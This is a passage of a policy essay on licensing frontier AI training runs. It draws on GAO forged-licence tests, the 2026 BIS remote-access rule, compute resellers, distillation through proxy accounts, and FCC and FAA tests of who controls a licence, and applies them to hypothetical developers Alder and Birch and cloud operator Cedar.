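In the 2022 test, GAO forged licences instead of applying for them. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that the investigators made them from images they found on the internet. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American sellers accepted copies and shipped the material, which GAO's investigators refused on delivery and sent back. The law required sellers to check licences with a regulator only for larger quantities than GAO ordered, but a real buyer could have combined the smaller quantities.

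To check the licence, a foreign seller phoned the state that had supposedly issued it. Officials there realised that the document was a forgery and called the FBI. The shipping paperwork, invoices and companies' websites had not exposed the deception. GAO notes that the seller had no duty to check and stood to lose the sale.

The NRC planned a rule that would make all such sellers confirm licences with the regulator, but its commissioners split two to two in March 2024 and the rule did not go ahead. GAO recorded no change in the NRC's position as of March 2026. A training-licence law could avoid this gap by never accepting a copy of the licence as proof. Cedar would have to confirm the licence with the authority, including how much computation it permits. Checking the amount matters because in 2007 and 2016 GAO altered genuine licences to get more radioactive material than they allowed.

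### Privacy and cost

These checks would leave the authority holding home addresses, passport details and bank records for Alder's owners. A leak could expose wealthy people to blackmail or kidnapping. Investors may also have lawful reasons to hide their holdings from rivals, and any competitor would want the file on Alder's staff, data and training plans. Cost is another objection, and the experiments with agents and banks suggest that much of the financial industry's compliance spending may go on forms that provide little useful information.

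When critics object to the cost of licensing, its supporters reply that frontier developers are few and large. Egan and Heim report that the Treasury's financial-crime agency, which oversees reporting for the entire American financial system, was to have about 350 staff in 2024. An authority with perhaps a dozen applicants a year could be a fraction of that size and still give each one several weeks of an experienced investigator's time.

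This addresses the cost better than the loss of privacy. An investor in Alder gives up just as much privacy whether the authority has ten files or ten million. But a small authority can protect its files better than a public register, because it does not have to publish the owners' names. Officials could also inspect the most sensitive material, such as training data, at Alder's office without taking a copy. Cedar would only need to know that the authority had approved Alder's owners and when it last checked them.

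Large companies also have complicated owners, such as investment funds that may have hundreds of investors of their own. Tracing every one would be expensive for no benefit. The authority could trace investors with large stakes or special rights and ask the fund manager to certify that the rest have no say over Alder and no claim on its models.

### What an applicant could have to prove

An authority could ask Alder for evidence that it is really a developer, as well as evidence about its owners. No licensing authority has tried this with frontier training, so the suggestions here are inferences from the tests above. Such checks would mainly catch front companies. An established developer that later lends its licence to Birch would pass them, because it has all the evidence the authority would ask for.

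Staff are probably the best evidence. Payroll and tax records would show how long Alder has employed its engineers and whether another employer paid them until last month. An official with technical knowledge could interview the people responsible for the training run separately and ask what they would do if a few hundred chips failed overnight or the model stopped improving. Someone who had only been coached would struggle with the second or third follow-up question. Birch could transfer some of its own engineers to Alder, so the authority should also ask where Alder's engineers worked before and whether they have a right to return to those jobs.

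Data would be useful evidence too. A developer preparing for a frontier run needs a huge collection of text and other material, contracts for whatever it has bought, and software to prepare it all. It will normally have trained smaller models first, so Alder could show the records of those experiments and let the official choose one for its engineers to explain. A front could copy Birch's data in a few days, but inventing a year of failed experiments and the engineers' arguments about them would be harder.

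The money deserves the most attention because the sum is so large. Alder's run would use about 190,000 chips for 90 days, or roughly 410 million chip-hours, which would cost about $820 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Alder should show where the whole sum comes from and what each investor, lender or customer will get in return. An ordinary investor gets shares, but a lender who will receive a copy of the weights looks much more like the real user, whatever the payment is called in the contract.

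An official learns less from visiting an AI developer's premises than from visiting those of a company that handles radioactive material. Alder's chips, for example, are at Cedar, and its engineers may work from home. A visit is still worthwhile because the official can meet people who were not expecting to be interviewed. The official should give little notice and return shortly before the run, since an office that was busy in March may be empty by September.

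A new developer may not have all of this when it applies. Investors might not commit $820 million until they know that Alder can get a licence, and engineers might not join until the money is there. The official in GAO's third case in 2016 dealt with a similar difficulty by accepting promises. The authority could instead give Alder a conditional approval, which Alder could show to investors and recruits but Cedar could not accept for training. The authority would grant the licence once an official had interviewed the engineers and seen the money in Alder's account.

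## Renting and reselling computing capacity

An authority could trace all of Alder's owners and still not know who is using the machines Alder rents. A reseller, a company that buys computing capacity and sells it on, can give a new customer access within minutes without moving any chips.

Several companies may be involved in renting out a single chip. One owns the building and supplies the power, another owns the servers, and a third runs the cloud service. A broker might then buy a year of capacity from the cloud service at a discount and resell it by the week. Most of this trade is ordinary. Big buyers get lower prices, small buyers want short contracts, and a developer that finishes a training run early can recover some of its costs by selling its remaining weeks.

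Suppose Cedar leases 40,000 H100s for a year to an imaginary reseller, Dogwood Compute. Cedar gives Dogwood one administrator account and sends it one monthly bill. Dogwood installs its own software, which gives each of its customers a login and a share of the chips. Cedar's records then show 40,000 busy chips and a customer that pays on time. Dogwood's records contain the names, payments and logins of the people using the chips. If one of Dogwood's customers is another broker, Dogwood doesn't know who is using that share either.

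Cedar would see more if Dogwood only found the customers and handled billing, and each customer opened its own account at Cedar. How much an operator knows about a resale therefore depends largely on the contract it signed, though the technology can limit its knowledge further. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that customers may share computing resources and that jobs may move between connected sites, so even a diligent operator can struggle to tell whose work ran where.

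Dogwood would find it harder to hide a frontier training run than a customer's name, because the chips in such a run constantly exchange results. Suppose Dogwood reports eight customers with 5,000 chips each, but Cedar's network equipment shows all 40,000 chips exchanging data as one cluster. The eight customers are probably one, which could do about 1.2×10^26 FLOP of training in 90 days. Nobody has tested this check on resellers, and a customer could disguise its traffic, but the check would at least help Cedar decide when to ask Dogwood for an explanation.

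### The American rule on remote access

The US rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* is meant to trace rented capacity to its user. BIS published it on 19 November 2026, and it took effect that day. Export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but renting the same chips in another country seemed to be legal. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the rankings of chip importers as companies built data centres there to supply computing power to China.

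Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule would not apply to a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, because nobody has exported those chips.

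BIS sets the limit at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a rating of a chip's peak speed:

*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the numbers*

A multiply-accumulate operation counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group, so 758 H100s would reach the limit of 12,000,000. Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit when each chip is faster. According to the National Law Review, 223 of Nvidia's B300s, or four racks of its GB300 system, would exceed it.

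The agency has chosen a low number by its past standards. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. BIS never enforced that rule, and the new one formally repeals it.

The rule is less clear about whose use counts towards the limit. BIS's summary refers to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, and its more detailed account to "an entity". If the limit applies to all restricted customers together, a data centre with ten of them, each using 100 H100s, risks exceeding it. If it applies to each customer separately, the data centre is well under the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit in terms of a single company, while most other law firms use the plural. A training licence would have to be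 clearer, because resellers often serve many small customers.

The rule covers one way of splitting up capacity by adding together "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites networked to operate as a single pool. The connection can be digital, without a dedicated cable. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest. This might help a data centre that runs many small jobs, but it would do little for a frontier developer, because sites that can work together on one training run are almost certainly linked.

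### How much training the limit allows

A customer using exactly 12,000,000 TPP of capacity for 90 days could do roughly this much training with 16-bit numbers, if it achieved 40% of peak speed:

*12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17 FLOP/s*

*7.5×10^17 FLOP/s × 40% × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3×10^24 FLOP*

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 43 times the customer's total and would take more than ten years at that speed. Alder's licensed run, at 5×10^26 FLOP, is more than 200 times that total. Training with 8-bit numbers could double the total, but it would still be far below either run. BIS also has reason to keep the limit low because it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

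TPP also measures how much capacity a customer can use at one moment, whereas a training licence would count the total work. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for a day is far over BIS's limit, yet it can do only about 3.4×10^23 FLOP. Another company could rent 750 H100s, stay just under the limit, do the same amount of work in two weeks, and then carry on for years.

Cedar would need to measure both the amount of capacity in use, to see early that a customer was able to do a frontier run, and the running total, to see when the customer had used up its permission. If the capacity goes through a reseller, both figures are misleading unless Cedar can divide them among the reseller's customers.

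### Looking past the first customer

The rule requires the company that sells the chips to investigate. The seller must get information about the checks the data centre runs on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to the National Law Review, BIS included ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

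Data centres have a strong reason to answer, because they need chips and BIS counts a failure to answer against the seller. But other companies stand between the seller and the people using the chips. If Dogwood were a customer of a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia or a server maker would be relying on the data centre's account of what Dogwood had said about its own customers. Each company could pass on a false answer without knowing it was false.

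According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), sellers that ship chips without a licence must also warn recipients that they will need BIS's permission if they later start serving restricted companies above the limit. A data centre that has received such a notice can't easily claim ignorance. For a training licence, the equivalent would be a notice from Cedar to every reseller, and Dogwood would have to pass it on to its customers.

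Since 2023, American exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted place. Many companies took this phrase to mean the company that received the chips, but Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited in that way. Under the agency's reading in the rule, the requirement also covers a restricted company that bought the chips indirectly, or that was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre. A primary user is one that uses more than 50% of the data centre's total computing power.

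The 50% test and the 12,000,000 TPP limit apply to different customers. Suppose a data centre in Singapore has 10,000 H100s and a Chinese company rents 4,000 of them. The company has only 40% of the capacity, so the older requirement would not apply on that ground, but the new limit would because the company has more than 758 chips. If the company instead rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a smaller data centre, it is below the new limit but is the main user, with 60% of the capacity. On BIS's reading, whoever supplied chips for that arrangement should already have had a licence.

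A majority test would be a poor way to identify the real user of a training licence. Alder could keep 55% of its 190,000 chips for its own work and let Birch use the other 45%. In 90 days, Birch could do about 2.6×10^26 FLOP of training, more than twice the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, and Alder would still count as the main user. A licence should instead apply to each training run, whatever share of the chips it uses.

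BIS interprets the same wording in the new rule as covering a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a company inside them. This arrangement is closer to contract training than to resale.

### Earlier attempts to check remote users

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have made American cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers, which American regulators could not easily reach. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, described the details while the proposal was pending.

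Each cloud company would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and anyone who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them, and would have had to ensure that each of its foreign resellers had one too. The company would have had to record customers' payment details, the places they would connect from, and the IP address and time of each administrative login. Customers would have had to report changes in ownership, and the company would have had to refuse accounts to customers it could not verify.

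The cloud company would then have certified every year that its resellers were following their programmes. If the Commerce Department asked for a reseller's programme, the cloud company would have had ten days to supply it. It would also have had to drop any reseller that failed to fix an identified problem within 30 days or made no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use. Gilbert + Tobin wondered how anyone would write a standard as vague as "good-faith effort" into a contract.

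Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers' training runs for models that could be useful in cyberattacks. This duty could begin during a run, if the cloud company or reseller only then realised what the model might do. A check only at the start would miss a customer that later changed its plans. A training licence would have the same problem if Dogwood's customer declared a small project and then expanded it.

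Gilbert + Tobin expected the proposal to come into force later in 2024 largely unchanged, but the department did not finalise it that year. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for reporting training runs. The identity checks kept their main legal basis, an older order that Trump had signed in January 2021. Even so, the proposal is useful mainly as a model for drafting, because it has produced no evidence on whether cloud companies can police their resellers.

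The government then added some checks on remote users to individual export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200. Applicants must show that the buyer's know-your-customer procedures will prevent unauthorised remote access, and list certain remote users. The rule also caps shipments of each chip to China at 50% of the volume shipped to American customers.

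Requiring a list of remote users is a good idea for training licences, because the applicant has to make a specific statement before it gets anything. But the list goes out of date as soon as the buyer takes on another customer. For example, Alder might name three honest users in March and add Birch in June.

Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026.

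### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows why regulators began to worry about who uses chips as well as where the chips are. It split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023 and quickly became a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. American officials began investigating it in 2024. In October 2025, the press reported that its purchases came to about $2 billion and that the Commerce Department was examining whether it had helped companies in China get around export controls. Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating it.

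Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Nvidia said it had looked into the matter and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products, and it described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud of a kind the export rules allowed. In November 2026, the American government put Megaspeed on a list of restricted parties, an administrative measure that doesn't require officials to prove a crime in court.

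Nvidia's answer deals with where the chips are. In the Super Micro case, the alleged front had to fill storage sites with dummy servers because the real ones had gone. A cloud company that rents its chips to customers in China needs no dummies, because an inspector would find every server in place and working. To learn who is using the servers, the inspector would need the company's customer records and a way to verify them.

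Megaspeed's position, like that of any company renting chips to Chinese companies, also depended on what the law was at the time. If such rentals were lawful, a cloud company could offer them openly and had no reason to hide its customers. If BIS's reading of the 2023 requirement is right, some of them needed a licence. The case is therefore less informative about how well resellers can hide a user than the smuggling prosecutions are about hiding chips.

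### Reselling access to models

Other resellers sell access to finished models. Their customers send questions to a model such as Claude and get answers back, without controlling the chips it runs on. This matters to developers because of *distillation*, in which one developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, going through commercial proxy services that resell access to models. It also said one proxy network had operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

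The figures come from the company that says it was wronged, but they show why such resale is hard to stop. They average about 670 exchanges per account, which one keen user could reach alone. If an account is closed, the proxy service can replace it cheaply and its customer loses almost nothing.

A frontier training run can't be split up this way. If Birch rented ten chips through each of 20,000 accounts, the chips wouldn't work as one machine unless Cedar set up fast connections between them. If Cedar closed the account, Birch would need to find another huge cluster, and there are few of them. An operator checking resold training capacity therefore has a much easier job than Anthropic, provided it looks at how the chips are connected as well as the names on the accounts.

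A reseller of training capacity can give Birch a complete set of weights, while a proxy service supplies only answers, which Birch would still have to use to train its own model. But good answers may let Birch reach a given level of ability with less computation, possibly little enough that it needs no licence. Better checks on capacity resellers would not prevent this, because a FLOP-based licence requirement depends only on the computation in Birch's own training. Developers would have to address it through their terms of service and by monitoring accounts.

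### Objections to the rule

The sharpest complaint about the November rule is that it is partly retroactive. A company that supplied chips in 2024 for a data centre with a Chinese main user may now learn that it broke the law. BIS advises such companies to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing.

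The industry has good evidence for its position. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS said in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. In 2025 the agency also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, parts of which would have restricted cloud services to China.

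BIS could reply that its old opinions dealt with selling computing power as a service, whereas the 2023 requirement concerns shipping the chips. A company might be free to provide the service and still need a licence to export hardware for it. This argument is reasonable as a reading of the regulation's wording, but weaker as a defence of how BIS treated the companies, since a careful exporter reading the opinions would probably have concluded that remote customers were allowed.

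The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the new limit as "a logical extension of existing controls". That is easier to defend, because it would make little sense to stop a company in China from buying 10,000 chips but let it use the same chips in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, takes the same view in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He says China had exploited such loopholes for years, though he gives no estimate of how much computing power it got that way.

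Other objections are practical. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may now need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to that information. A reseller may also refuse to name its customers because its customer list is its main commercial asset. If Dogwood tells Cedar who its customers are, Cedar could offer those customers a lower price.

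Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which arrangements qualify for this period. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January, but they have to comply with it in the meantime. They may also get limited help from the Commerce Department. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published ten days before the rule took effect, describes the department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

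BIS has tried to limit the burden by exempting commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users. The computing power must serve only that purpose, a report must be filed with BIS, and systems that include generative models don't qualify. The exemption spares online shops a licence, but it relies on a description of work that the data centre operator normally can't inspect. A restricted company could tell a data centre that its 2,000 chips rank videos and then use them to train a language model.

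Powers' concern about cost matters more for small data centres than it would for frontier training. Renting 758 H100s, the number at BIS's limit, for 90 days would cost about $3.3 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A company selling that much capacity can afford to ask who is using it, but its profit might be only a fraction of the $3.3 million. Even an expensive investigation would hardly affect the price of an $820 million training run.

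### What a licence could require of resellers

A training-licence law could apply several of these ideas to resellers, adapted to long training runs. The proposals below are inferences from export controls, and no licensing authority has tried them.

Resellers should have to name their larger customers to the authority before giving them access. BIS's limit of 12,000,000 TPP per customer would be a sensible place to start. With that limit, Birch would need to divide a run of 10^26 FLOP among at least 43 supposedly separate customers to avoid notice, and get all their chips working as one cluster without Cedar asking why. Customers below the limit could stay anonymous, which would spare most universities and small companies.

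Dogwood could keep its customer list from Cedar, a competitor, by sending the names to the authority instead. The authority would check who owns each customer, then give Cedar a reference number and an approved amount of capacity for each one. Cedar would compare the reference numbers with the groups of chips that were exchanging data. If two customers' chips joined into one cluster, Cedar would tell the authority, which knows who the customers are. The authority could also add up one customer's purchases from several resellers, which no single operator can do.

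The licence should cover only the holder's own training. If Alder sold spare capacity to Dogwood, Alder's licence would not cover Dogwood's work, and any customer planning a run above the threshold would need its own licence. Alder would also have to tell Cedar about the sale in advance. Otherwise, Cedar would go on treating the work as Alder's, and the resale could easily become a loan of the licence.

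For runs that need a licence, the law could allow only one reseller between the operator and the real user. Longer chains make it easier for each company to blame another company's customer, and a customer spending hundreds of millions of dollars has little need for several brokers. Each customer should also have a separate account at Cedar, even if Dogwood sends the bills. Cedar would then have less reason to hesitate before suspending a training run, because it could do so without cutting off Dogwood's other customers.

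A simpler form of BIS's presumption about silence would work well here. If Dogwood can't say who is using the chips, Cedar doesn't connect them. The 2024 proposal gave resellers 30 days to fix problems, which would be too long here because Birch could do a third of its training in that time. Dogwood might get two or three days to explain a suspicious cluster, after which Cedar would pause the job and keep a copy.

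Given the complaints about retroactivity, a new law should state which existing leases it covers and from what date, and it should give resellers time to rewrite their contracts before it takes effect. It should not punish a reseller for an arrangement that the authority had previously said was allowed. Operators and resellers will be the authority's main source of information about who uses large clusters, and they will volunteer less of it if a later reading of the law could make their reports evidence against them.

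Dogwood could still lie about a customer, or believe a customer that lied. Either way, the authority would have a false name for a specific group of chips on a specific date. It could compare that name with the payments Dogwood received and the people who logged in, and ask the named customer to explain what it was training.

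## Subcontracted training and the question of who is in charge

A reseller can hide who is using Cedar's machines. When one developer trains a model for another, Cedar may know exactly whose engineers are using them but not whose model they are training.

Developers have ordinary reasons to hire each other. Few engineers know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one job for three months, notice early that a model has stopped improving, and restart from a saved copy after a failure. A company with money, data and customers but no such engineers can get a model sooner by hiring another developer's team than by building its own. Others hand over only part of the work, such as cleaning the data, writing the software that divides the job among the chips, or the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Three organisations developed Jais, an Arabic language model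 released in 2023: a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, a university in Abu Dhabi, and Cerebras, an American maker of AI computers.

Companies can therefore divide the work in almost any way. Alder's engineers might run a training job for a model that belongs to Birch. Or Alder might hire some of Birch's engineers to work on a model that is entirely Alder's. Login records would point to the wrong company in both cases.

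American radio and aviation regulators have had to settle similar arguments, in which one company held the licence and another supplied the money or did the work. Both consider more than whose name is on the licence.

### Who controls a radio licence

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses companies to use particular radio frequencies, such as those for mobile phone networks. In 2014 it announced an auction of more than 1,600 licences, with a 25% discount for businesses whose average annual revenue was $15 million or less. A big company could have got the discount by bidding through a small one, so the FCC also counted the revenue of any company that controlled the bidder. This included companies with *de facto* control, meaning control in practice, whatever the formal voting rights.

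SNR Wireless was formed 14 days before the application deadline, and Northstar Wireless eight days before it. Neither had directors, officers or revenue. DISH, a telecommunications company with revenue of more than $13 billion a year, held 85% of each. The two companies together won 43.5% of the licences with bids of $13.3 billion, and claimed discounts of about $3.3 billion.

The FCC decides who has de facto control by asking six questions, called the *Intermountain Microwave* factors after a 1963 decision. *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017), Judge Pillard's opinion for a federal appeals court in Washington, lists the questions and the FCC's answers.

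| Question about the small company | What the FCC found |
|---|---|
| Who controls its daily operations? | DISH managed engineering, marketing, record keeping and contract negotiations |
| Who employs, supervises and dismisses its staff? | It had too little money to hire enough staff, and needed DISH's permission to pay anyone more than $200,000 a year |
| Does it have unfettered use of its facilities and equipment? | It could not offer a service incompatible with DISH's, and DISH had not yet chosen its own |
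| Who covers its expenses? | DISH financed about 98% of the winning bids, and the company could borrow no more than $25 million elsewhere |
| Who receives its revenue and profits? | The owners shared profits on paper, but DISH's loans of billions of dollars came first |
| Who makes and carries out its policy? | DISH decided the technology, the timetable for building a network and the bidding strategy |

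The contracts also contained general clauses that gave SNR and Northstar the final say over staff and unfettered use of their equipment. The FCC gave these clauses little weight, because more specific terms left the two companies no practical way to use those powers. For example, to replace DISH as manager without cause, they would have had to give 12 months' notice and repay their loans at a higher rate of interest.

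DISH had also set terms under which the partnership would probably end in a buyout. Judge Millett (2022) recounts in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* that each company would have one 30-day window to make DISH buy it out at a guaranteed profit. A company that did not use the window would owe billions of dollars within two years and have far too little revenue to pay. For the first ten years, neither company could sell itself to anyone else without DISH's consent.

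The FCC refused the discounts in August 2015. SNR and Northstar bought some of the licences at full price and gave up the rest, which cost them about $516 million in interim payments. In 2017 the appeals court agreed that DISH controlled both companies, but it sent the case back because the FCC had not warned them that they would get no chance to correct their contracts. The companies revised the contracts, the FCC again found that DISH controlled them, and the court rejected their second challenge in June 2022.

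The companies had one rather good argument, which was that FCC staff had previously approved a discount for Denali Spectrum, whose main investor also owned 85%, supplied the capital and acted as manager. The court held that this approval did not bind the FCC, because the staff had given no reasons beyond the word "granted". That may be sound law, but it doesn't help an investor trying to work out what is allowed. Pillard also called part of the FCC's reasoning about equipment "relatively thin", since small providers usually have to use technology compatible with their investor's.

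Unlike the front companies in the chip-smuggling cases, SNR and Northstar had disclosed their relationships with DISH. The FCC did not find that they had lacked candour, and it let them keep any licence they paid for in full. The dispute was over whether the agreements gave DISH control of the two companies. It lasted more than seven years from the end of the auction, long enough for thirty 90-day training runs. A training authority would have to rule on a contract before the run started, and give reasons that other developers could follow.

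### Leasing radio frequencies

The six questions made it hard for a licence holder to rent out spare frequencies, because the FCC expected the holder to keep close working control of all the equipment that used them. In 2003 the FCC adopted a looser test for leases. According to its *Radio spectrum, efficient use promotion; secondary markets development; regulatory barriers elimination*, the old standard had impeded "innovative and efficient leasing arrangements" that did not need FCC approval under the statute.

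The new rules allow two main kinds of lease. Under a "spectrum manager" lease, the holder stays responsible for the tenant, must know what the tenant is doing and make it follow the rules, and notifies the FCC. Under a "de facto transfer" lease, the tenant takes over day-to-day control and most of the responsibility, and the FCC must approve the arrangement.

Contract training could work similarly, with a notice when Alder stays in charge and an application when Birch takes over. However, the FCC can be lenient about leases because it can order a lessee that causes interference to stop transmitting. A training authority could not undo the delivery of a finished model, so it would have reason to require approval more often.

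### Who controls a flight

In American aviation, *operational control* means authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. A company that sells charter flights needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and it must keep operational control of every flight it makes under that certificate.

Platinum Jet Management, a Florida company, leased three business jets but had no certificate. From November 2003 it used the certificate of Darby Aviation, an Alabama charter company, which added the jets to its approved fleet. The Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2005) reports that Platinum paid Darby monthly "certificate fees" of several thousand dollars. Their agreements gave Darby the power to market and operate the jets, but in practice Platinum sold the flights, hired and trained the crews, sent them out, paid for maintenance and kept the maintenance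 records.

On 2 February 2005, one of the jets failed to take off from Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. It ran off the runway and across a six-lane highway, hitting a vehicle and then a building. The two pilots and two people in the vehicle were seriously injured, but nobody died. FlightGlobal's *Report on 2005 Challenger 600 accident blames US authority's Birmingham, Alabama office* gives the primary cause as the crew's failure to work out the aircraft's weight and balance. The jet was too heavy at the front to lift its nose. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2006) lists as a contributing factor that Platinum flew charters without proper certification.

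Darby had a procedure that could have caught the problem. Platinum's pilots had to fax their weight calculations before each charter flight, but nobody at Darby had to check them. Some pilots routinely understated the weight of the empty aircraft, and anyone who compared a few of the forms would probably have noticed. Darby did not know about the Teterboro flight, and the captain had not yet received the training he needed to fly charters for Darby.

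The FAA inspectors responsible for Darby knew about its agreement with Platinum but had never visited Platinum's base. When the FAA reviewed 85 charter operators after the crash, it found signs that similar agreements were common. The broker that booked the flight had not asked to see a certificate, and its staff later told investigators that they would have accepted a copy of Darby's. Cedar would make the same mistake if it accepted Alder's licence from any company that claimed to be working with Alder.

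### What the FAA changed

The FAA suspended Darby's certificate in March 2005 and lifted the suspension later that year. In October it published a notice explaining when a certificate holder has too little control. The holder must know its pilots' flight and duty status in a timely way, be able to tell the crew to delay, cancel or divert the flight, and have enough authority to make them obey.

In December 2006 the FAA added a standard condition to charter certificates. AVweb calls the change a direct reaction to the NTSB's findings. A later version appears in the FAA's *Identification of Direct Employees Exercising Operational Control* (2018). Under it, a certificate holder can't transfer its responsibility to anyone else, and that responsibility overrides any contract. Before each flight or series of flights, a manager employed by the holder must confirm that the crew is qualified and the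 aircraft airworthy. The holder must also make sure its pilots know they could face legal action for following the aircraft owner's instructions instead of the holder's.

The condition is especially strict when an aircraft's owner supplies a pilot along with the plane, which aviation lawyers call a wet lease. A charter company may enter a wet lease only if the owner is also authorised to carry the public. The rule also applies when the owner can veto the charter company's choice of pilots until only the owner's pilots remain.

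Shackelford's *FAA Issues Revised Guidance on Operational Control* reports that about 20% of charter certificate holders still lacked the new condition in mid-March 2007. The FAA warned these holders that they would lose their authority to fly charters that summer. It also ordered inspectors to examine every charter operator's system of control. The FAA's *Special Emphasis Inspection* (2007) told the inspectors that renting out a certificate "typically warrants emergency revocation action".

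The FAA's policy on operational control hurt some honest charter operators. Holland & Knight's *FAA Implementing New Policy on Operational Control for Charter Operators* (2007) describes significant problems for some operators and for the owners whose aircraft they flew, even though the basic policy should not have surprised the operators. An authority that allowed loose training contracts for years and then banned them would probably cause similar problems.

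The aviation test fits contract training better than the radio test does. DISH owned most of SNR and Northstar, so an ownership check would have found the connection. Platinum used Darby's certificate under a contract, and Alder and Birch might also have no owners in common. A training authority could look at who controls each run, as the FAA does for each flight.

The aviation test would still need adapting, because a flight crew makes many of its important decisions on the day of the flight, while developers make many of theirs months before the run starts, when they choose the model's size and training data. An inspector who looked only at who gave orders during Alder's run could miss the company that had planned it.

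### The client as provider in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or general-purpose AI model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. If Birch hired Alder to train a model and then sold it under Birch's name, Birch would have a provider's legal duties even if Alder had done all the training.

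A training licence could copy the idea that having a model developed counts as developing it, but not the whole definition, because Cedar has to decide before training starts, when nothing is on the market yet. Birch might also keep the model for its own research and never sell it.

American export controls also depend on who the client is. Mondaq (2025) reports a government warning that supplying chips to train models "for or on behalf of" companies based in China may require a licence if the models could support weapons or military intelligence. The November 2026 rule on remote access also covers some contract training.

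### Five questions for a training run

No regulator has yet applied a test of control to a frontier training run, so the questions below are inferred from the radio, aviation and European rules.

Whoever decides a model's size, training data and intended capabilities has more influence on it than the people who keep the chips running. Early plans, messages and small experiments would show who made these decisions. A clause stating that Alder has sole control of the design would prove little, since SNR and Northstar had similar clauses.

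To satisfy something like the FAA's notice, Alder would need to know what the training run was doing, be able to order a pause, and have engineers who would obey. The authority could test this by asking Alder to pause the run for ten minutes and watching whether its engineers waited for permission from Birch. The authority should also check how much stopping the run would cost Alder. If Alder would owe Birch $820 million for ending the run early, it is unlikely to end it over a safety concern.

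Who pays for the training is easier to establish than most of the other facts, but it is weak evidence of control by itself because banks and investors often fund other companies' projects. DISH's financing counted against SNR and Northstar mainly because DISH also managed them and restricted their borrowing.

One sign of who is in charge is who would lose money if the model turned out badly. A contractor that gets its fee whatever happens is selling a service, while a developer that stands to lose its own money is probably training for itself. Companies can disguise who bears the loss with a loan that the borrower never expects to repay, so the authority would have to read the loan agreements as well as the training contract.

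Any list of who receives the weights should include anyone with a right to buy them later, anyone who gets a partly trained copy, and anyone with exclusive use of the model over the internet. Keeping track of the weights is a technical problem, but the contract should at least name everyone entitled to them.

The authority shouldn't turn the answers into a score. The FCC says that several investor rights, each acceptable alone, can together amount to control. One answer may also be enough. If Birch will end up with the weights of a frontier model, the authority has reason to examine Birch even if Alder made every decision during training.

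### Alder trains a model for Birch

In a clear case, Birch writes the specification and supplies the data. It pays $820 million for the chips and pays Alder a $60 million fee, whether or not the model is any good. Birch approves each stage of the work. When the job ends, Alder delivers the weights and deletes its own copies.

In a mixed case, Alder designs the model, drawing on its own earlier work, and Birch contributes a large collection of scientific data. They share the cost of the chips, and both keep the finished model.

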